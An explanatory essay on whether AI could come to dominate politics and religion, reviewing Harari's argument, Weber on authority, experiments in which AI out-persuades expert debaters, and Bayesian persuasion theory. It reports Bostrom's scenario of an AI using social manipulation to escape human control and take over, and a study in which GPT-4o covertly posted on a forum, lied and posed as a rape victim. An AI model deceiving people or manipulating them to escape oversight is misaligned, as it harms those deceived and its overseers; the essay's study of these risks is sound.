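# Whether AI could come to dominate politics and religion, and what influence people would keep

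## The question, and the difference between skill, influence and authority

Politics and religion depend largely on talk. Candidates ask for votes, advisers brief ministers, preachers explain scripture, and people take their troubles to a priest or an imam they trust. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of this work, in writing and in speech. Whether these systems could come to dominate politics and religion, and what influence people would keep if they did, depends on how far skill with words gives power over people.

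As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest systems act as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. But a proof convinces anyone able to check it, and voters and believers mostly don't make up their minds by checking proofs.

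### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the boldest case that skill with words will be enough. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, and The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) gives the gist in its headline. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) shows how he got there. If thinking means putting words in order, he argued, AI already thinks better than many people, and so "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". As premises and a conclusion:

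1. Law and religion consist of words.
2. AI handles words better than many people do, and will soon handle them better than people in general.
3. Whoever handles the words of an institution best takes the institution over.
4. So AI will take over law and religion.

Harari asserted that AI is pulling ahead with words, but he made his claim about law and religion conditional. He never stated that whoever or whatever uses words best will take over. His conclusion depends on that step, which is by far the most doubtful part of the argument.

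"Taking over" can also mean either doing the work or making the decisions as well. AI could take over the drafting of contracts, bills and sermons while judges, legislators and bishops still decide what counts as law or doctrine. Harari's argument depends on the second meaning.

Harari's best example is Judaism. He said that human authority there comes only from learning the words in books, and that an AI can easily read and remember all the Jewish books, which no person can. AI would have the strongest claim to authority if learning were enough, but many learned people are not anyone's rabbi, and a community has some say in whose rulings it follows. Harari also granted that religion may be more than its texts. He described an old tension between the letter and the spirit, and said there is so far no evidence that AI systems feel anything.

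In the discussion afterwards, included in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari came closer to filling the gap. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired it, pointed out that people still enjoy the Olympics although machines and animals outperform the athletes, and wondered whether they would go on valuing human authors in the same way. Harari replied by asking whether an investor would follow a human consultant with a sympathetic life story or an AI with no life story but better advice.

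That example does show how skill can lead to control, through a good record rather than eloquence. But it applies poorly to religion, because an investor finds out within some years whose advice made money, while a person who asks how to atone for a wrong has no such result to check. Voters can see some results of the advice they follow, but less clearly than investors can.

Harari's other example was the British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost his country to them. The mercenaries had swords, so we can learn little from the story about what words alone can do.

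Harari ended the talk by asking the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits. He warned that in ten years it would be too late to decide. If mastery of language were enough to give AI systems authority, nobody would have to grant it. The question only makes sense if people and their institutions hand authority over, by a decision or by failing to make one.

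### Earlier versions of the worry

A Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, raised a related fear in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He imagined a "governing machine" that would collect data on markets and opinion, predict what people would do and pick the state's best move. The state would become the best-informed player in every game, able to offer all the others a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any true computers existed when Dubarle wrote, and none in France.

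He doubted that the machine would arrive soon, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change as people react to how the game unfolds. He thought such a system could be stable only if a skilled player exploited a mass of ignorant ones, or if the players had enough goodwill to refer their decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener quoted the article at length in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He replied that the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, but warned that some people could use it to increase their control over everyone else. His description of the machine as crude is now badly dated, but his warning still applies because every AI system has a supplier, the company or state that builds and configures it and so decides what it will argue for.

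Dubarle's machine won by calculation and did not need to persuade anyone. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included persuasion among the skills an AI could use to gain power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, including strategy, hacking and "social manipulation". An AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He also thought that an AI with one strong skill, such as AI research, could use it to build the social skills it lacked.

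The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had argued that a small improvement in the human brain brought an enormous gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such gain, and that a superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. More intelligence need not mean proportionately more power, and Harari's argument, made twelve years later, is missing the same step.

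By 2023 the subject had moved from hypothetical machines to chatbots. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) listed reasons AI might persuade better or worse than people. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. It does not tire or lose patience, it can return to a person as often as is useful, and it can draw on its conversations with everyone else. The disadvantages they listed were that AI has no body or first-hand experience, and that people distrust new machines and the firms behind them. They left open whether people's tendency to conform to a group has any effect in a private chat with software. Fluent synthetic voices have since weakened the point about bodies, but AI still has no first-hand experience of things like the taste of food.

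Burtell and Woodside describe a less dramatic loss of control than Bostrom does. In their account, if AI systems hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs will come to follow the systems' output. Those beliefs may then depend on the few people who run the systems, or on whatever the systems have an incentive to promote. This can happen without anyone intending it, and their definition of AI persuasion covers any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, on purpose or not.

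Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most quoted forecast. In a post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", with some very strange outcomes as a result. He did not define superhuman persuasion, but it could reasonably mean persuading people clearly better than the best humans can across many settings, not only in short text conversations.

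Two years later his emphasis had changed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried about a single model that talks to the whole world, learns from it, and unintentionally "subtly convinces you of something". His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. Altman hoped he was right. Cowen's observation and Altman's worry could both be right, because a model that hardly changes any one person's mind may still shift a population's views if it nudges everybody the same way. Altman also said that people trust other people far more than AI, even where the AI is better. If so, AI will gain influence more slowly.

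### What separates skill from authority

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether by sound reasons or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Skill at either is an ability that a person can have without ever using it. Influence is the effect on what others actually think and do. People with authority get to settle a matter, and others treat it as settled.

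A speechwriter in a parliament may write better than anyone else there, and her speech may win over a dozen undecided members. The bill still becomes law only when the members vote for it, and their votes count equally whether or not the speech moved them. Similarly, a lay theologian may read the Greek of the New Testament better than her bishop does, and priests all over the diocese may preach from her books, but she cannot ordain priests.

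The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1961) held in *Between Past and Future* that authority excludes both force and persuasion. Persuasion assumes that speaker and listener are equals, and "where arguments are used, authority is left in abeyance". A father who argues with his daughter about bedtime has, for the moment, stopped relying on his authority as a parent.

On this view, an AI that won every debate would be no closer to having authority, because its listeners would still expect reasons. If they stopped expecting reasons and accepted its answers unchecked, they would be deferring to it. Arendt would probably not have called that authority either. She thought authority required a hierarchy that both sides recognise as right, and that it had vanished from the modern world. Few living politicians could meet that standard. Her distinction helps us avoid mistaking debating victories for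 power, but it does little to explain why people still obey governments, for example by paying taxes.

### Why people obey

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) named three grounds on which people accept a ruler's authority as legitimate, meaning that the ruler is entitled to be obeyed. Under tradition, they obey a patriarch or prince because people always have. Under charisma, they obey a particular person, such as a prophet, war leader or great demagogue, because they believe that person has an extraordinary gift. Under legality, they obey whoever holds an office under valid rules, within the limits of that office. Weber added that in practice people also obey largely out of fear, hope and self-interest, and that the three types rarely occur in pure form.

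Of the three, only charisma rests even partly on persuasive skill. Followers obey the charismatic leader "because they believe in him", and they can do so without finding his arguments sound. A demagogue wins that belief mainly by speaking, but a war leader wins it through victories. Software can attract something like it. Burtell and Woodside recount how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that a chatbot he was testing was sentient, and how one user of the companion app Replika described the bot as a "wife kind of thing". Both showed some of the devotion to a person that Weber thought charisma consists of, though neither case involved obedience.

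Skill helps only indirectly in gaining authority that rests on tradition or law. An AI has no ancestors or ancient customs of its own, though it could speak for a tradition that people already follow. Under the law, people gain office by election or appointment. Persuasive speakers have an advantage in both, but a candidate who argues better and loses the vote does not get the office.

Like Harari, Weber thought that much of politics consists of words, since people conduct it in public through speech and print. Yet he observed that journalists hardly ever became party leaders, while newspaper owners, such as Lord Northcliffe in Britain, gained more and more political influence. He attributed the journalists' lack of advancement to the daily work of writing for a living. An AI doesn't need to earn a living, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But the writer is still separate from the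 owner, and the AI's supplier is in the same position as a newspaper owner like Northcliffe.

Expert officials are the more troubling precedent. Weber observed that in routine business the trained head of a ministry's division was more powerful than the minister, because he understood the technical problems and the minister did not. The minister had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, such as a vote, a veto or an office. The division head had much of the real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. Economists have since modelled this distinction. The official's power depended on knowing more than a superior who was too busy or too ignorant to check, and it required no charisma and little eloquence.

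### From one conversation to obedience

Harari's missing step is therefore really several steps, and each requires something that the one before does not supply.

| Step | What it requires | A human who got this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade one person | Skill in conversation | A good doorstep canvasser |
| Reach many | Access to an audience that will pay attention | A popular columnist |
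| Become a relied-on adviser | Deference: people stop checking | A minister's expert official |
| Hold office | Formal authority, under rules that allow it | A head of state who signs whatever the cabinet sends |
| Be obeyed | Officials, citizens or believers who comply | A government whose laws people keep |

The order is not fixed. Weber's division head exercised real authority without holding the minister's office, and a prophet may have obedient followers but no office. Giving advice looks like the easiest way for an AI to gain authority without office, since no law has to change and no one has to announce anything. A ban on AI candidates or clergy would not prevent this.

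The obstacles also differ from step to step. Stubbornness, like that of Cowen's students, is an obstacle to persuading one person. Distrust of machines matters more for becoming an adviser, and constitutions and ordination rules matter for holding office. Experimenters have mostly studied conversations, which they can run in an afternoon with paid volunteers and a questionnaire, but nobody can use that kind of trial to test whether a parliament or a church would obey an AI.

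## How AI compares with expert human persuaders in conversation

In typed conversations with strangers, leading AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. The main evidence is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick the most striking analysis to report after seeing the results.

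### How the experiments worked

The first three experiments measured opinions on UK policy. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them with either a human persuader or an AI, and the two took turns typing messages, usually for about 14 minutes. Nobody told participants which they were paired with. Afterwards, participants rated the position again.

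People's answers can change between two sittings even if nobody argues with them. To allow for this, the team had some participants chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. If agreement rose by 2 points in this control group and by 10 points among people who talked to a debater, the debater's effect would be 8 points. That is an average, so many people may have moved slightly or a few may have moved a long way. It doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

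Six AI models took part, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade mainly by supplying information. The humans chose their own approach. They could not paste text into the chat, which stopped them from using AI-written answers but also from using prepared passages of their own.

### The human opponents

The team started with 132 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. To find better amateurs, it held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people tried to persuade 2,634 others. It invited roughly the best tenth of these persuaders to compete against AI, and 87 did.

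The debaters were an even stronger group. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also voted on which positions everyone would argue, so the contest took place on topics they thought they could win. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each on the job.

| Human group | Pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
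|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
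| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was about 13 points. The expert debaters beat the random lay people by 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by a larger margin, 4.6 points.

None of the individual people behind these averages seems able to match AI. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive person, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

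AI's lead over the human persuaders was much larger among people who had initially disagreed with the position. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. But a campaign looking for converts would still care most about the people who disagree.

The task did not quite match the experts' usual work, since debaters train to convince judges and canvassers usually talk rather than type. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better. But the best debater did only slightly better than the average one, so making up the 4.6-point gap would take a lot of extra skill.

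### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

As recently as 2025, pooled evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which would be half a point on a 100-point scale if people's answers had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

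The models in those studies were older, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. The format probably mattered as well, since in seven of the twelve comparisons people read a single message, usually under 200 words, and could not reply.

When Hölbling and colleagues took model, topic and format into account together, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. They warn against relying on this result because twelve data points are very few for an analysis with that many factors. But it suggests how the tie and the later defeat could both be right. AI's strength may be producing a lot of relevant material quickly, which it can't do in a short one-off message.

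### Where the advantage came from

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this let AI fit more checkable claims into a conversation, such as claims about a hospital waiting time or the cost of a policy. AI made about 37 of them per conversation.

The team first tried to help the debaters catch up. Of the original 56, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could argue against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's views, and look up what AI would have written at any point.

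The coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before the coaching. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with AI conversations from their own experiment.)

The team then limited AI's messages to about the length of a debater's and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

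The slower AI made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it nearly 12 points lower on 100-point scales. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found it more human. AI's normal advantage therefore seems to come more from the information it provides than from its charm.

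Across all 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, those with more claims on average were more persuasive, and the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Among the human persuaders, too, those who made more claims had larger effects. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

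The slowing test is good evidence that speed and length matter. The evidence that the number of claims in particular matters is weaker, because shorter and slower messages differ in other ways too. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the results. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of about 1.6, which brought them to four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made 12 and was only as persuasive as they were. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, and AI normally makes up for this by making more of them.

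It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, had already suggested that information helps make AI persuasive. In its experiments, which had 76,977 participants, 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, enough to turn a ten-point shift into a fifteen-point one, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Larger models were also more persuasive, but model size and tailoring arguments to the individual both mattered less than training and instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told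 AIhub that the model most heavily optimised for persuasion moved people on the opposing side by 25 points.

The finding on tailoring is surprising because people often fear that AI will profile each listener and look for weak spots. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found something similar with GPT-4 on immigration and school policy. Neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic message sent to everyone. Neither study rules out that tailoring could work better for a system with access to years of someone's private conversations.

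However, asking for facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. Providing more information may be the main way today's models persuade people without being the only way.

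### False claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used an automated system that searched the web to check the claims in their experiments. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners felt they had learned just as much from them. Few people could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

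AI doesn't have to make false claims to persuade people. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones.

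Persuaders might therefore lose fairly little by being honest. If true claims work as well as false ones, a supplier that insists on accuracy loses only the extra claims its system would have invented, and on a well-studied topic the system may not need to invent any. But listeners apparently won't punish a supplier that doesn't insist on accuracy, so accuracy depends on the people who train, instruct and check the system.

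### From opinions to donations

People give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The canvassers were 18 people from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

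Here AI used a different strategy, explaining what a donation would achieve. The team made the change because of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a pair of studies with 14,779 UK adults. The studies had shown that AI conversations could get people to sign real petitions and give money, but that dense information, the best method for shifting opinions, was less effective at getting people to act. The most convincing argument may therefore not be the best one for getting people to vote or volunteer.

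The sum was also tiny, and participants had only just earned it. The result may differ for larger payments. AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* describes a working paper in which AI phone agents were substantially worse than human callers at getting people with overdue loans to pay. Those borrowers had to find the money themselves, and they were speaking rather than typing, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains AI's worse performance. But it does show that the Save the Children result doesn't hold for every request for money.

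### Candidates, and how long the effect lasts

Opinions about well-known politicians may be harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the US think tank AEI, reports that in the American experiment, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. That was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

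In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the shifts were about 10 points. The shifts may have been smaller in the US because Americans had already heard a lot about Donald Trump, so an AI had less to tell them. This would fit with the importance of information in persuasion. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, that using facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

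Participants in the voter study knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them, but their views still shifted. So although nobody told participants in the British experiments what they were talking to, AI's success there probably didn't depend on people mistaking it for a human.

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the shift in the voter study remained weeks later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their participants the policy questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people answered. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had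 a detectable effect on a new £1 choice about four and a half months later.

The team had not planned this follow-up in advance, and 1.9 points is a small effect. But the result helps to answer one doubt about such experiments, that participants may just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. People who had done that would be unlikely to still give shifted answers most of a year later.

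At the follow-up, AI's effect had kept at least as large a share of its original size as the humans' effect had. It was reasonable to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, fast messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner.

For politics, the fading of persuasive effects matters more than AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points. If a campaign held one good conversation with each voter in the winter, little of the effect would remain by the autumn. The campaign would need to talk to people close to the vote or repeatedly, and the British experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

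### Speech, trust and willing listeners

All four British experiments used text, which favors a fast writer. AI's average reply would take about two minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace. A debater could say her 54 words in about twenty seconds but needs a minute and a half to type them. If AI leads mostly because it produces more words, its lead should shrink in spoken conversation.

The most relevant experiment used real phone calls but no human callers. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which the political scientist Ethan Busby led and *PNAS* published. His team recruited about 4,300 US adults in 2025 for calls about defence spending or aid to the poor. According to a Russian newspaper report, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026), the calls lasted two to three minutes and GPT-4o supplied the arguments, in 14 synthetic voices. Participants knew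 beforehand that they would deal with an AI, and on average their views moved towards the side it argued for.

The researchers tested whether a male AI voice persuades better than a female one given the same instructions, and overall it did not. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's own summary, reports that female voices were somewhat less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. So AI can change minds in spoken conversation, and in much less than 14 minutes, but the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better on the same call.

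Face-to-face contact might favour humans more. A speaker in the room has a face, a reputation and something to lose, which may count for a lot in a courtroom or a church. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but caution that earlier research found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. It also found that adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

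A more serious limit is that the persuaders and their listeners were strangers. People often take political and religious advice from someone they know, and a message from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective because of who sent it. The debating champions in these experiments had no such advantage, unlike a parish priest who had buried a listener's father. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already trusts. By the same reasoning, AI would be more persuasive if people came to trust it as they trust a friend, but experiments based on a single chat with an unnamed partner can't measure that effect either.

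The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour to stay and read. Outside a study, people can close the window, and most don't want to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an appraisal for the research organisation Forethought, Linch concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) fits that view. A single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion had very little effect.

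## How far AI persuasion and strategy could exceed human skill

Persuasion could be like noughts and crosses, which any careful child can learn to play perfectly, leaving machines no room to do better. Or it could be like chess, in which programs far surpassed the world champion long ago. If even a perfect persuader could sway listeners only slightly more than the best humans do, AI already has most of the advantage in conversation that it will ever have.

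### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Sceptics argue from evolution that the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of how far listeners can be persuaded. People who could win allies and mates by talking probably left more descendants, and so did people who could tell when a talker was cheating them. Proving theorems gave our ancestors little advantage, so on this view AI's greater progress in mathematics is unsurprising.

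Sceptics also argue that politics is hard to learn through practice. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result within minutes. A politician may wait four years to learn whether a strategy worked, and even then can't tell how much the economy affected the result. Political careers also involve a lot of luck. Most famous leaders rose to power only once or twice, in one country and one set of circumstances, so we don't know whether they could have done it elsewhere.

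The argument from evolution is incomplete because evolution could improve human persuaders only within the limits of a human body and lifetime. People also evolved to run, but a bicycle is faster. A human persuader talks to one person or one crowd at a time and forgets most of what people say, while many copies of an AI system can talk at once and draw on a shared memory. A human candidate doesn't have time to spend fifteen minutes alone with each voter, but an AI candidate could. It could raise each voter's own worries unprompted, then give a public speech vague enough for everyone to think it reflects their private conversation.

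Human resistance to persuasion also evolved against human persuaders. When somebody writes 600 words in answer to a question, we tend to take the effort as a sign that they care. An AI can write a long answer with almost no effort, but readers may still take its length as a sign of care. They may also learn not to, since people learn to recognize new tricks.

Developers can give a model some of the practice it needs in persuasion by running thousands of short conversations and training it on the results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* did this, but it measured opinions straight after each chat, and nobody has an equally quick way to measure success in building a party or a religious movement. AI may therefore pass the best humans sooner in selling and fundraising, where results are quick to measure, than in politics.

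The experiments with debaters partly support each side. AI beat even the best individual human, so persuasion in typed conversation can exceed the human range. But AI won by writing more and faster, and there was no sign that it had found kinds of arguments that people couldn't.

### Forethought's levels of ability

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) sorts persuaders into rough levels. The lowest is the median person, followed by the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making sales, and then the best humans, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Superhuman persuaders would rank above them all, without needing to hypnotise anyone.

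Linch uses "persuasion" to cover far more than winning arguments, including changing what people expect others to do. For example, if a plotter convinces each general that all the others support a coup, that belief can lead them all to support it.

On this broad definition, Linch places the AI of mid-2026 between expert and peak human level in the laboratory, but only between the median person and the median professional outside it. Linch bases the lower rating on the lack of visible effects so far and on how quickly businesses have adopted AI. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted it at about the normal rate for office work, while software firms adopted it faster. Linch still thinks AI is "reasonably likely" to far surpass the best humans in the near future, but gives no number or date.

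Laboratory tests may understate how persuasive AI can be. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o that used r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, which scored at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly let the model post on the forum, where it ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. It lied freely, and one of its accounts posed as a rape victim. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first test measured how good the arguments looked and the second measured whether people changed their minds. But an AI that can lie about who it is can use tactics that a university ethics board would rule out.

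After reports in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch thought it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated research. If automated research comes first, evidence from today's chatbots is less informative, because AI systems could then work on persuasion themselves.

### A limit on persuading a rational listener

Economists have worked out one limit on persuasion exactly. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to decide each case correctly. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if, after hearing the evidence, she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must by law report the full result, and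 the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty people in every 100. His best choice is an imperfect investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it gives these results:

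| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So she convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She still can't do better, because she can't tell from the evidence which 30 are innocent.

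The prosecutor can't do better either. A rational judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should have been more suspicious already. Call her starting belief *p*, her threshold for convicting *t*, and the share of defendants she convicts *c*. Her belief is at least *t* in the cases where she convicts and at least zero in the rest, so its average is at least *c* × *t*. That average must equal *p*, and therefore:

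*c* ≤ *p* / *t*

In the example this gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. (If *p* is above *t*, the judge convicts everyone without persuasion.) If the judge required 90% certainty, she would convict at most a third of defendants, slightly more than the 30% who are guilty. If she required only 50% certainty but initially believed that 1% were guilty, she would convict at most 2%.

This derivation doesn't depend on how clever the prosecutor is. A superintelligent prosecutor might find the best investigation sooner, but he could not get a 61st conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he cannot lie or hide results, but lying would not get him past the limit if the judge knew when and how often he lied, because she would give his reports less weight. The limit applies to the average over many cases, so strong evidence can still make her certain about a particular defendant.

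Real listeners rarely have this much protection. Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory applies to people who understand how the information was produced. If the judge thinks the prosecutor used the investigation in the table, but he actually used one that always points to guilt, she would convict all 100 defendants. A voter talking to a chatbot is in a similar position, because she doesn't know which facts it left out or what its supplier told it to argue for.

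The judge may also start with the wrong belief. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study rational people who begin from different beliefs. If 60% of defendants were guilty but the judge still thought 30% were, the investigation in the table would lead her to convict, of every 100 defendants, all 60 guilty people and about 17 of the 40 innocent ones. She would convict 77 people, although she expected to convict 60. The formula limits how often she expects to convict, which matches how often she does convict only if her starting belief is accurate.

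A perfectly rational listener has also worked out everything that follows from what she already knows. No real person has done this, so a good argument can change someone's mind without any new evidence, and a persuader can choose which arguments to bring up. Most people also can't check many facts during a conversation, and the British experiments found that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. AI could therefore become much more persuasive by exploiting what listeners don't know or haven't thought through. The formula is more useful for working out how listeners can protect themselves, since it suggests that they gain most from knowing who chose the evidence and how.

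### What rival persuaders change

Suppose the defendants' lawyer can order tests as well. For the 60 cases that pointed to guilt, she orders a test that separates the guilty from the innocent. Thirty people go free, and the prosecutor is back to 30 convictions, because he can add evidence but can't make the judge forget the new results.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can lead persuaders to reveal either more or less. They find that it never leaves the listener knowing less than collusion would if, roughly, each persuader can add to whatever the others reveal. A defence lawyer who couldn't afford a laboratory, for example, would not meet this condition.

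The listener does better in other models. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many they would reveal everything. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the listener picks a single persuader but still gets the whole benefit of the information, provided the persuaders are even slightly unsure what their rivals want. A laboratory study, Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, provides some support. A lone persuader used a partly misleading investigation, as the 2011 theory predicts, and listeners went along with it, but two competing persuaders revealed more in total.

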